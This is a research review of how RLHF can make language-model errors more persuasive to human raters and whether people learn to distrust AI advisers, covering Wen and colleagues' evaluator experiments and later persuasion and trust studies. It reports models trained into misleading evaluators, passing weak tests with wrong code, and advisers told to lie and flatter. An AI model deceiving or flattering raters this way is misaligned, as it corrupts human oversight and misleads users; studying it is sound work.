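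For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable solutions. They didn't rerun this training, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

### The reply, and what survives

In a reply included in the re-examination's version on LessWrong, an online forum, Wen and colleagues argue that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article. They still regard the result as unintended deception, though they accept that people may disagree about what qualifies.

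The comparison with busy raters is partly fair, because raters often judge answers about documents they have barely read or events they can't observe. But even a rater with only three minutes can look up a quotation, which a reward model can't do without the passage. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier experiment, whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model, also had a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine, but the reward model had no such tool.

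Chandna and colleagues also object that the original paper never mentions these limits. A table in that paper's appendix does omit the passage from the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the passage from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so readers could hardly have worked out what happened.

The human results hold up best. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had access to the whole passage, and they accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. The code problems change the explanation for how the model became so persuasive, but they don't change the evaluators' judgments.

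The reading experiment doesn't show what standard RLHF does. Training improved accuracy when the passages were available, but could do little except make arguments more appealing when they weren't. The programming result is stronger evidence, although its reward came from two easy tests rather than a model trained on raters' judgments. The results suggest that RLHF can make errors more convincing when the reward contains little information about correctness, but the size of the effect under good conditions is still unknown.

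Even when raters learn to discount misleading outputs, a reward model trained on their labels may not. Suppose a rater discovers that the model invents quotations and starts checking each one against the passage. Her labels will now favor arguments with genuine quotations. A reward model that never sees the passage can't tell which quotations are genuine, so it can't learn this preference from her labels. It may even learn to reward quotations in general because she approves of the genuine ones.

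### Training models to persuade

Two persuasion studies tested the effects of training models directly on people's reactions. Both measured changes in political attitudes rather than whether people accepted wrong answers.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. In most conditions, a model tried to change the participant's mind in a conversation of two to ten turns.

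One experiment compared two ways to make open models more persuasive. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained the models to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations. For the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the language model produced at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This method selects outputs without changing the language model, so it isn't quite RLHF, but it similarly favors outputs that score well on a model of human reactions.

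Selection by the reward model increased attitude change by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Imitation raised accuracy by 4.89 points, but its 0.26-point increase in persuasion was not statistically significant.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Both were newer and far larger than the models Wen and colleagues used. OpenAI's training methods aren't public, so the comparison can't show whether RLHF caused either change.

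The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive, and they look more like a by-product of saying more. More persuasive models tended to make more factual claims of every kind, and some of the extra claims were wrong. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell by another 2.51 points but it became no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion.

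In the most persuasive conditions, conversations contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across the study were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That works out to roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9. This is a serious problem for someone trying to judge the model, who would have more chances to catch an error but also far more claims to check.

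Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) got a different result for preference training in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They randomly assigned 835 American participants to read either neutral or model-written short texts on ten political issues. Participants stated their position on each issue before and after reading.

The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it from refusing requests to persuade. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they applied IPO, a preference optimisation method that trains a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The better answer in each pair was the argument that had changed people's ratings more in earlier research.

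Attitudes changed by an average of 0.103 on the study's scale after the conspiracy training, 0.178 after the imitation training and 0.185 after preference optimisation, compared with 0.056 for neutral texts. In standard deviations, imitation added 0.30 and preference optimisation added another 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero.

But the study can't rule out a useful gain. With about 175 people in each group, the estimate of 0.03 has a margin of error of roughly 0.21, so the true effect could be as high as 0.24. The preference pairs also came from the same arguments the model had already learned to imitate, as Dalmiere and colleagues point out, so it had little new to learn. They didn't preregister the study, and their planned analysis assumed that people's starting attitudes didn't change the effect of training, which turned out to be false.

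The methods differed enough that the two studies don't contradict each other. Hackenburg and colleagues generated new replies at every turn and picked the best, based on data from tens of thousands of conversations. Dalmiere and colleagues refined a model on a fixed set of written arguments. Wen and colleagues' reinforcement learning was closer to Hackenburg and colleagues' method in one respect, because the model kept producing new outputs and training reinforced those that scored highest. This can produce persuasive features that were not in any training example.

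Attitude change is also a poor substitute for a false positive rate. Someone can support a policy more strongly after hearing only true claims, or be persuaded by an argument overall while rejecting one of its facts. A question such as whether space exploration is worthwhile also has no reference answer to score against. These studies show some of what training can do to a model's outputs, but neither shows that people became more likely to accept a particular error. Neither study used a newer model to repeat Wen and colleagues' before-and-after test of evaluators.

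### What the designs reveal about learning

Wen and colleagues' experiment met some of the conditions for learning. Mistakes cost the evaluators money, and the models didn't change during the evaluation. But the researchers report no ground-truth feedback after the practice stage or during the main task, and they hid whether each output came from the model before or after RLHF. Evaluators therefore couldn't track how often the more misleading version was wrong. At best, they could notice that certain features, such as tangled code, seemed to go with errors.

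The raters had little time to notice that the model was unreliable. If one person judged each output, the ten programmers saw about 50 programs each. The 35 readers saw about 30 answers each, assuming that new judgments of the earlier outputs were collected for each reward model. Before RLHF, the programmers' verdicts were right about 69% of the time and the readers' about 58%. In the earlier numerical example, raters with similar accuracy needed roughly 55 and 230 questions, respectively, to recognise an unreliable source without feedback. They needed more if they read the model's answer before forming an opinion.

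No evaluator saw the same question twice, which a study of learning requires. But Wen and colleagues report only averages over all judgments, not results by the order in which evaluators saw the questions. A false positive rate of 65% could mean that evaluators accepted about 65% of wrong answers throughout, or that they accepted 75% at first and 55% by the end.

If the original records preserve the order of judgments, someone could check whether evaluators learned with exposure without running a new experiment. The two reading set-ups probably included about 250 wrong answers from the model after RLHF. Someone could compare how often evaluators approved these answers in the first and second halves of their work. The difference would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a fall of 12 points or more would be detectable. A smaller improvement could easily go unnoticed, and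 there would be far too few judgments to tell which individuals had learned.

The effort results also give reason to doubt that suspicion alone would help. A programmer who grew wary of the model might write four simple tests instead of two. But training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and some wrong programs passed four or five tests that evaluators wrote. The programmer would need a different kind of test, and without feedback would have little reason to think the simple tests were missing errors.

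The persuasion studies provide even less evidence on this point. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had only one or two conversations, too few to show how trust changes with experience. Dalmiere and colleagues' participants each read ten texts from the same source in random order, so comparing the first few with the last few could show whether persuasion wore off, but the published analysis averages all ten into a single score. Even if the effect did fade, participants might have grown tired or come to distrust every text, since nobody told them which claims were false.

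## Experiments that vary an AI adviser's track record and the feedback people get

Wen and colleagues' evaluators never found out which of their verdicts were wrong, so that experiment couldn't show whether feedback would have made them harder to mislead. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by varying how often an AI adviser was right and whether people learned the correct answer after each conversation with it. People who got this feedback became less willing to follow an adviser that kept being wrong, while people without it followed that adviser about as often as one that had always been right.

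Earlier researchers had found that people can learn how good an adviser is even without feedback. Jones and colleagues' result disagrees with this, probably largely because of how they chose their questions. That choice also affects how far their result applies to raters.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Half the questions were about physics, such as which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward. The rest covered probability, logic and general facts. Jones and colleagues picked questions that people often get wrong, and average accuracy in the first two experiments was 49%, no better than guessing.

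Each participant then discussed five of the questions in a chat window with "an advisor", which in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. For every conversation, the researchers told the model to build rapport and to argue for one of the two answers as persuasively as it could, lying if that helped. The participants' instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct, but not that it had been told to argue for a particular answer. Conversations could last up to five minutes, though in the first experiment they averaged just over one. Afterwards, participants answered the question again.

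In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, twice or never, depending on the condition. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the main measure was how often participants switched to its answer. "Always right" and "always wrong" therefore describe only the first four conversations. Whatever its record, the adviser could defend a right or a wrong answer in the fifth, except in Experiment 3, where it always defended a wrong one.

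| Experiment and source of advice | Feedback | Switched to always-right adviser | Switched to half-right adviser | Switched to always-wrong adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
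| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

### What people learned from feedback

The 123 psychology undergraduates in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after every conversation. Their fifth question was one they had been unsure about (average confidence 21%), so some of them would have switched answers without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance rate as (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's initial confidence, so it falls from 50% for someone with no confidence to 0% for someone who is certain. The chance rate averaged 40%.

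The always-right adviser persuaded 95% of participants, significantly more than the always-wrong adviser's 61% (p = 0.005). The half-right adviser persuaded 80%, which on this measure wasn't significantly different from either of the others. Trust also shifted during the first four conversations. When the advisers disagreed with participants, the always-wrong adviser's persuasion rate fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth, while the always-right adviser's rose from 80% to 95%. The always-wrong adviser recovered in the fifth conversation, probably because participants were less sure of their own answers there.

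Still, 61% is a high rate for an adviser that had just made four errors in a row. In the earlier numerical example, four errors would move a rater from even odds to 625 to 1 that the model was unreliable. With only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because a person can choose the answer it argues against, but most participants didn't do this. Jones and colleagues suggest that a well-argued case can distract people from the adviser's record.

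The distrust also extended to correct answers. The published percentages imply that the always-wrong adviser persuaded 12 of 16 people when its fifth answer was wrong, but only 10 of 20 when it was right. The always-right adviser persuaded 23 of 24 and 15 of 16, respectively. Feedback on a bad record therefore seems to have reduced the adviser's influence more when its fifth answer was correct. These groups are very small, but the measure of how far participants' confidence moved shows the same tendency, and the difference between the two advisers on that measure is significant (p = 0.042). The participants were being reasonable, since four errors out of four gave them no way to tell when the adviser might be right. But a rater who learned the same lesson would distrust accurate outputs as well as misleading ones.

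A good track record may also make people more likely to accept errors. After seeing the adviser get four answers right, 23 of 24 people accepted its first wrong one. Sobel's model predicts this kind of vulnerability. If developers gave raters feedback on a model that was usually right, the raters might accept more of its rare errors.

### The same conversations without feedback

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 new undergraduates, who got no feedback. The three advisers persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them, and persuasion did not change systematically over the first four conversations. This result contradicted Jones and colleagues' prediction that people would rely more on the better adviser even without feedback.

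In the first conversation, when the adviser had no track record, it persuaded 88% of the participants it disagreed with if its answer was right and 54% if its answer was wrong. So some participants noticed that a wrong argument was weak, but resisting it didn't make them trust the adviser less by the fifth conversation.

Jones and colleagues think participants may have been confident enough to keep their own answers, but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Someone who is 80% confident might keep her answer when the adviser argues the opposite, but she would still see a one in five chance that the adviser was right, so the disagreement would lower her trust in it only slightly. With feedback, she would know that the adviser had made an error instead of only suspecting it.

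The first two experiments took place at different times, with different students, so in Experiment 3 Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to get feedback or not. They also made persuasion much harder by having the adviser, on the fifth question, try to talk each participant out of the correct answer they had given with the most confidence, 95% on average. The estimated chance of switching without persuasion was only about 3%.

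With feedback, the always-right adviser succeeded with 67% of participants and the always-wrong adviser with 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the always-right adviser and 48% for the always-wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard error of that difference is about 10 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss of trust in the always-wrong adviser, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the 46-point gap seen with feedback.

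One result suggests that people without feedback may have learned a little. Over the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers grew significantly. The always-right adviser's success rate rose from 65% to 100%. But only 18 of its fourth conversations involved a disagreement, and its success rate fell to 38% in the fifth, when it argued for a wrong answer that participants were especially sure to reject. The same growth didn't appear in Experiment 2.

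### What a one-line hint can teach

A persuasive adviser might keep people's trust by building rapport or giving good explanations. Jones and colleagues tested whether a track record matters without either by replacing each conversation with a single line from "the LLM Assistant" for half the participants in Experiment 3. The line named one answer as correct and gave no reason.

Hints persuaded fewer people than conversations did, 17% against 42% overall. But people who got feedback still learned whether to follow the hints. They switched to the always-right source 25% of the time and to the always-wrong source 6% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

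A bad track record instead of a good one cut the odds of persuasion by a factor of about eight in conversation and five for hints, and the difference between the two was not statistically reliable. The gap in percentage points was larger in conversation (46, compared with 19 for hints), but the percentages for hints were closer to zero and had less room to fall. Jones and colleagues conclude that people may simply be learning how well the source's answer predicts the truth. Conversation was more persuasive than hints whether the source had a good record or a bad one. However, only a few people switched after a hint from the always-wrong source, so the test could have missed a real difference.

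Explanations did have the advantage of persuading people more often when the adviser was right. Without feedback, over the first four conversations, people sided with the explaining adviser in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hints were no more persuasive when they were right (25%) than when they were wrong (32%). Arguing for a wrong answer can expose its weaknesses, and readers can sometimes spot them.

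How well people tell good advice from bad depends on what they already know. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI adviser's correct advice was barely more successful than its incorrect advice when participants were 50% confident in their original answer. When participants were 90% confident, correct advice was about 17 points more successful. High confidence mostly protected people whose answers were correct, but on these questions 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A model's explanation gives the least protection to raters who rely on it because the subject is unfamiliar.

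The wording of the conversations may help explain why wrong answers were so persuasive. When arguing for a wrong answer, the models made false statements in 94% of conversations and misleading ones in 68%, according to an automatic classifier that Jones and colleagues checked against human coders. The coders agreed poorly on which statements were misleading, and raters might also find this hard to judge. If the adviser complimented the participant in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about two and a half times as high, even after allowing for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

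### Human advisers and the starting level of trust

Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human ones. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and had some of them act as advisers. Like the AI, the human advisers had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available. Everyone who received advice also got feedback, and their adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations.

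In the last conversation, the AI adviser persuaded 90% of participants when it had a perfect record and 55% when it had been right half the time. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, which were too close to distinguish. Participants didn't know in advance which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to the AI identified it correctly afterwards.

Perhaps people expect software to behave consistently, so after four good answers they expect a fifth. A simpler possibility is that the human advisers explained themselves badly. Even when defending a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One said that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. Someone who hears this may doubt the adviser even if feedback confirms the answer.

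In the first conversation, before the AI adviser had any record, it won 83% of disagreements, while the human advisers won 50%. Experiment 2 had already suggested that people trust an AI adviser without a proven record, because the always-wrong adviser without feedback was almost as persuasive as the always-right adviser with feedback. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and falls when feedback reveals errors, with little sign that a good record raises it. They had expected people to start out wary and trust the adviser more as it proved reliable.

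Research on human advice has found a similar pattern. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people quickly form an opinion of an adviser and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain.

The evidence that trust starts high is stronger than the evidence that a good record doesn't raise it. In Experiment 4, the planned comparison for the AI showed a small, non-significant rise in persuasion, from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last. But the adviser defended the right answer in most of those first conversations, which made it more persuasive there. Using only the half-right adviser's first conversations, Jones and colleagues got a starting figure of 74%. From that baseline, persuasion rose to 90% after a perfect record (p = 0.041) and fell to 55% after a half-right one. In a broader analysis, the rise was not significant (p = 0.098).

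Experiment 3 supports the same conclusion. Participants followed the always-right adviser 67% of the time with feedback but only 38% without it, a gap of about three standard errors. Feedback raised trust in the good adviser about as much as it lowered trust in the bad one. In the other experiments, trust may have grown little because people already followed the AI so often that there was hardly any room for an increase.

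For raters, the high starting level is the more important finding. A new rater may begin by accepting most of what a fluent model says, and if she gets no feedback on its errors, her false positive rate may stay high.

### What people said about the adviser

After the last conversation, participants rated the adviser on scales from 1 to 7. In Experiment 1, 61% of those who had met the always-wrong adviser had just switched to its answer, but the group rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5, compared with 4.1 for the always-right adviser. They also knew it was often wrong, rating the frequency of its errors at 5.6, compared with 3.0 for the always-right adviser.

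Without feedback, an adviser's accuracy again affected participants' ratings of it more than it affected how often they followed it. In Experiment 2, participants rated the always-right adviser as making errors less often (3.0) than the other two (4.0 each), but followed all three equally. In Experiment 3, participants rated the always-wrong adviser as more deceptive than the always-right one, but didn't follow it less.

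People may have had a suspicion too weak to act on. Someone who had only 21% confidence in her original answer might doubt the adviser and still think its answer was more likely to be right. The timing of the ratings may also matter, because participants gave them at the end, when a direct question about errors could make them reconsider the adviser's arguments in a way they hadn't while talking to it. Jones and colleagues add that people might judge an adviser partly by how often they remember going along with it.

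A developer who wants to know whether raters have learned to discount a model would therefore do better to check their labels on outputs with known answers than to rely on asking them. Raters might honestly report that they have become sceptical while accepting as many wrong outputs as before.

The participants were also poor at working out why the adviser had been wrong. They rated how likely it was that the adviser had made errors or had incorrect information, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for an incorrect answer, which was the true explanation. In Experiment 1, participants rated the two explanations almost equally likely for the always-wrong adviser (5.7 for error and 5.9 for instruction). In Experiment 2, participants even thought the always-wrong adviser was less likely to have made errors than the half-right one.

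Jones and colleagues take this as a failure to distinguish ignorance from malice. That is fair, but a participant could think both were likely without contradiction, because the two questions weren't alternatives. A score of 5.9 out of 7 means people with feedback strongly suspected a deliberate set-up. They had also been told in the consent form that the study involved some deception, a clue that ordinary users of an AI system wouldn't get.

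Why a model makes errors matters to raters even if the model has no intentions. A persuasive argument is some evidence that an answer is right if errors are random, but much weaker evidence if training has selected errors because people approved of them. A rater who attributes the model's mistakes to carelessness may check a few more figures but keep trusting the answers that sound best.

### Why earlier experiments found learning without feedback

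In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) gave people a far simpler task. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which held more. They stated their confidence, heard advice from one of four virtual advisers, and could then revise their judgment. Half of the 46 participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, while the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

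Two of the advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Over 500 trials, participants met each of them about a hundred times. The more accurate advisers had more influence on people's judgments, even in the group without feedback. People also rated the accurate advisers as more competent, though this difference wasn't quite significant in the group without feedback (p = 0.07).

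Pescetelli and Yeung think that people used their own confidence in place of feedback. If a person is sure of her answer and the adviser disagrees, the adviser is probably wrong, but she learns little from the disagreement if she was only guessing. Over many trials, an accurate adviser will agree with her confident answers more often than an inaccurate one will, provided that she does better than chance and that she and the adviser don't make the same mistakes.

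Jones and colleagues prevented participants from learning this way. For the first four conversations, they chose two questions that each participant had answered correctly and two that the participant had answered wrongly. The always-right adviser agreed with the two correct answers and disagreed with the two wrong ones, while the always-wrong adviser did the reverse. Every participant was therefore right exactly half the time, and every adviser agreed with the participant half the time. By the earlier formula for learning from agreement, participants could not infer an adviser's accuracy from how often it agreed with them.

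Participants' confidence in their own answers also gave them little help in telling the advisers apart. The researchers chose the correct and the wrong answers that participants had been most confident about, and average confidence on these questions was 93% in Experiment 2. A participant who trusted advisers that agreed with her confident answers would have trusted all three equally.

Without feedback, people who couldn't learn from agreement and had only the quality of the arguments to go on didn't learn enough from four conversations to change whom they followed. This result doesn't rule out that people can learn an adviser's quality under other conditions without being told the answers.

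Yaniv and Kleinberger's task gave people another kind of clue about the quality of the advice. As Jones and colleagues describe it, people estimated the dates of historical events and got advice as a single year with a range around it. A very wide range suggested that the adviser didn't know. A guess of 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution was obviously absurd, while a guess of 1778 could remind people of what they half knew. When there are only two options, the wrong one rarely looks so absurd, and an adviser that can talk may explain it away when it does.

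The outputs that raters judge fall somewhere between these tasks. Unlike a choice between two options, a long answer can contain a date or quotation that a rater recognises as absurd. Raters also do better than chance on many questions, so they can learn something about a model's accuracy from how often it agrees with them. But if the model shares their mistakes, they may overestimate its accuracy.

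In their second experiment, with another 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung varied how often advisers agreed with the participant separately from how often the advisers were right. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time, because it tended to repeat the participant's errors, while another was right 80% of the time but agreed 60% of the time. Without feedback, people rated the advisers that agreed with them more as more competent, and the ratings did not track accuracy. Agreement also had the larger effect on influence, although accurate advisers still had slightly more influence than inaccurate ones. Accuracy therefore affected people's behavior more than their stated opinions, the opposite of what Jones and colleagues found. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings much more, but people still favored advisers that agreed with them.

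In a third experiment, three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. One tended to agree when the participant was confident, one when the participant was unsure, and one regardless of confidence. People trusted the first adviser most when they got no feedback and least when they did. Without feedback, they seem to have treated its support for their confident answers as evidence of competence, although it added little to what they already believed. They also trusted the adviser that agreed with unsure answers slightly more than expected, and not significantly less than the first adviser.

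Since RLHF can reward errors that raters miss, it could make a model resemble the adviser that repeats their errors. A rater who judged the model by how often it agreed with opinions she held confidently might then trust it more after each round of training, even if its accuracy hadn't improved. Neither study tested a model trained with RLHF.

### Hired raters and the five-conversation limit

Most of the evidence on learning about an AI adviser without feedback comes from undergraduates who took part for course credit. Jones and colleagues offered no reward for accuracy. The paid adults in Experiment 4 did respond to the adviser's record, but all of them had feedback, so the experiment can't show whether they would have learned without it. Paid raters may try harder, but extra pay for correct verdicts didn't protect Wen and colleagues' evaluators from being misled.

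Hiring people who know the subject might help less than expected. In Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, participants who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were more accurate at the start, but no harder to persuade. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. But the participants were students rating their own expertise, and few had advanced training. A practising lawyer judging the lease example would know much more about the subject than these students did about theirs.

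The adviser also differed from an RLHF model. It had instructions to persuade and, in the last conversation, always opposed the participant's original answer. An RLHF model has no such instructions, will often give an answer the rater already believes, and is unlikely to be wrong four times out of four. The adviser that was right half the time is closer to a model answering hard questions, but the evidence about it is weaker. Feedback clearly reduced trust in it only in Experiment 4, which compared it with an adviser that had a perfect record.

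When GPT-4.5 had to defend a wrong answer, it gave in to the participant in roughly 9% of conversations, and it rarely persuaded participants after giving in. Nearly half of these cases involved one puzzle, in which a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The model had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, although the correct answer is day 9. GPT-5 never gave in during 702 conversations. An adviser that gives in reveals its error, so participants without official feedback sometimes received more feedback than the design intended.

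All participants in these experiments also committed to their own answer before seeing the adviser's. Raters who read a model's output first have no such answer to compare it with. But they may be able to search for a source or run a program, which Jones and colleagues asked participants not to do. Looking things up would give raters some of the feedback that the experiments withheld.

People in the experiments received either immediate, certain and complete feedback or none. Jones and colleagues did not test delayed or partial feedback, which a rater might get by hearing about a disputed label a week later or finding a mistake while checking something else.

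Experiments 1 and 3 show that people can learn from four conversations when each one ends by revealing the correct answer, but four is very few for someone who has to judge an adviser by its arguments alone. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants had about a hundred encounters with each adviser, and a rater may see thousands of outputs from one family of models. If weak arguments leave even a slight doubt each time, that doubt could build up over weeks yet be too small to detect after four conversations.

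## Experiments that follow trust over a longer series of answers

A doubt too weak to show up after four conversations might become visible after ten or sixty. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten quiz questions while a language model or a paid human argued for right or wrong answers. People followed the models' wrong answers less often as the quiz went on, although nobody told them which answers were wrong. In longer experiments with feedback, a few errors made people cautious for many rounds.

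### A quiz with paid persuaders

The first experiment took place in February 2025 with 1,242 American adults from Prolific. Of these, 888 took the quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions either alone, with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz taker had up to three minutes to chat and answer.

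The 50 most accurate quiz takers who had faced a persuader and the 50 most successful human persuaders each won £10, twice the fee for taking part. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input might not be helpful. They learned the correct answers only in a debriefing at the end.

Liu and colleagues measured compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker gave the answer the persuader had argued for. Compliance with wrong answers was 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for human persuaders, and compliance with right answers was 88.6% for Claude and 85.1% for humans. Some of the wrong answers would have occurred without persuasion, because people who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Claude's arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy from 70% to 55%, and the humans' arguments lowered it to 62%.

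A second experiment tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, with 559 new participants. It had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only question types that appeared in both experiments. On these questions, compliance with wrong answers was 40.0% for Claude, 34.7% for DeepSeek and 28.2% for humans.

### How compliance changed over ten questions

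On the first question, compliance was about 13 points higher with Claude than with human persuaders, and about 7 points higher with DeepSeek. It then fell by about 1.0 point per question with Claude and 0.8 points with DeepSeek, but stayed level with humans. The table separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Persuader | Change per question, wrong answers | Change per question, right answers |
|---|---|---|
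| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.58 points (p < 0.001) | −0.45 points (p = 0.108) |
| DeepSeek v3 | −1.29 points (p < 0.001) | −0.43 points (p = 0.147) |
| Paid humans | −0.03 points (p = 0.938) | +0.24 points (p = 0.461) |

This looks like selective discounting, since only the fall for wrong answers was significant, but the estimate for right answers is too imprecise to rule out blanket distrust. Assuming a linear trend, compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell from about 53% on the first question to 39% on the last, and compliance with its right answers fell from about 91% to 87%. Sensitivity (d′) would then have risen from about 1.25 to 1.40. Under blanket distrust, sensitivity would have stayed at 1.25 and compliance with right answers would have fallen to about 83%, or by 0.8 points per question. The measured fall was 0.45 points per question, with a margin of error of roughly 0.55, so the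 true fall could have been that large.

Distrusting all of Claude's arguments would have been sensible in this quiz, because Claude argued for the wrong answer half the time, so its choice of side carried no information. If quiz takers had realised this, they would have given its arguments no weight, and compliance with wrong answers would have dropped to around 30%, the rate at which people went wrong alone. By the tenth question, compliance had fallen about 60% of the way from 53% to that level.

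### Learning or greater knowledge

Liu and colleagues also measured compliance after quiz takers saw through a wrong argument, which they defined as staying at least 80% confident in the correct answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. Afterward, overall compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5% with Claude and from 67.0% to 57.4% with DeepSeek.

People who know more are more likely to have this experience, and to have it early, so they contribute more of the answers that come after it. They would probably have resisted more even without it, so the comparison could show a fall even if nobody had learned anything.

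However, knowledgeable people should resist human persuaders too, and Liu and colleagues randomly assigned people to Claude or a human. With humans, compliance hardly changed after the same experience (60.0% before and 59.1% after). Differences in knowledge also do not easily explain the gradual decline over the quiz, because the same people answered the early and late questions. If later questions had simply been easier, compliance with wrong answers should have fallen with human persuaders as well.

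So quiz takers probably did respond to something about the models, but it may have been their style rather than their accuracy. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and both models repeated the same kinds of phrasing more often, so people might have grown tired of reading them. Believing they were talking to an AI doesn't seem to explain the response by itself. About half of those with a human persuader wrongly believed it was an AI, and their compliance with wrong answers didn't fall significantly either, though this comparison had little statistical power.

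A confident style could also have made errors more damaging to trust. Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", which were associated with higher compliance. But people who know an answer is wrong may think worse of an adviser who was certain of it than of one who sounded unsure. This would explain why catching a human in an error had so little effect, although Liu and colleagues didn't vary confidence experimentally.

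The result seems to conflict with that of Jones and colleagues, who found that an adviser's track record made no difference without feedback. But Liu and colleagues' questions gave people more chances to notice when the persuader was wrong. One asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or "Lassie Armstrong". For 12 of the 54 questions, more than 90% of people taking the quiz alone answered correctly. When a quiz taker is certain of the answer, an argument for the other side is as informative as being told the correct answer. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, had picked questions that people often get wrong and made every adviser agree with participants equally often.

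A rater may therefore learn from a few outputs on subjects she knows well, even if nobody tells her the answers to the rest. But an RLHF model may make few errors that raters easily recognise, since training discourages errors that they reject.

### Sixty rounds with confident errors

An earlier study, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), varied the AI's stated confidence. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence percentage. The questions were made-up trivia and mathematics problems with key information missing, so participants couldn't know the answers or look them up. For each answer, they judged whether the AI was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. They then saw whether the AI had been right and how much they had won or lost.

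In ordinary rounds, the AI was right 70% of the time. It showed 45–85% confidence when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong. One group saw only ordinary rounds. Other groups saw ten ordinary rounds, then a run of wrong answers with 70–100% confidence, then ordinary rounds until the end. The table shows the results after round 40, more than 20 rounds after the last confident error.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet after round 40 | Verdicts that were correct after round 40 |
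|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% |

A single confident error had no significant effect on bets, but three did. The effect stopped growing at around five errors. Each group had only 27 to 39 people, so small differences between groups may be due to chance. Five errors lowered bets by an estimated 1.4 cents compared with what the same people had bet before.

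In another group, the AI gave five correct answers with unusually low confidence. These participants also grew more cautious, but less than the group that saw five confident errors. They earned 4.2 cents per round afterwards, compared with 4.0 for the confident-error group and 5.2 for the group that saw only ordinary rounds.

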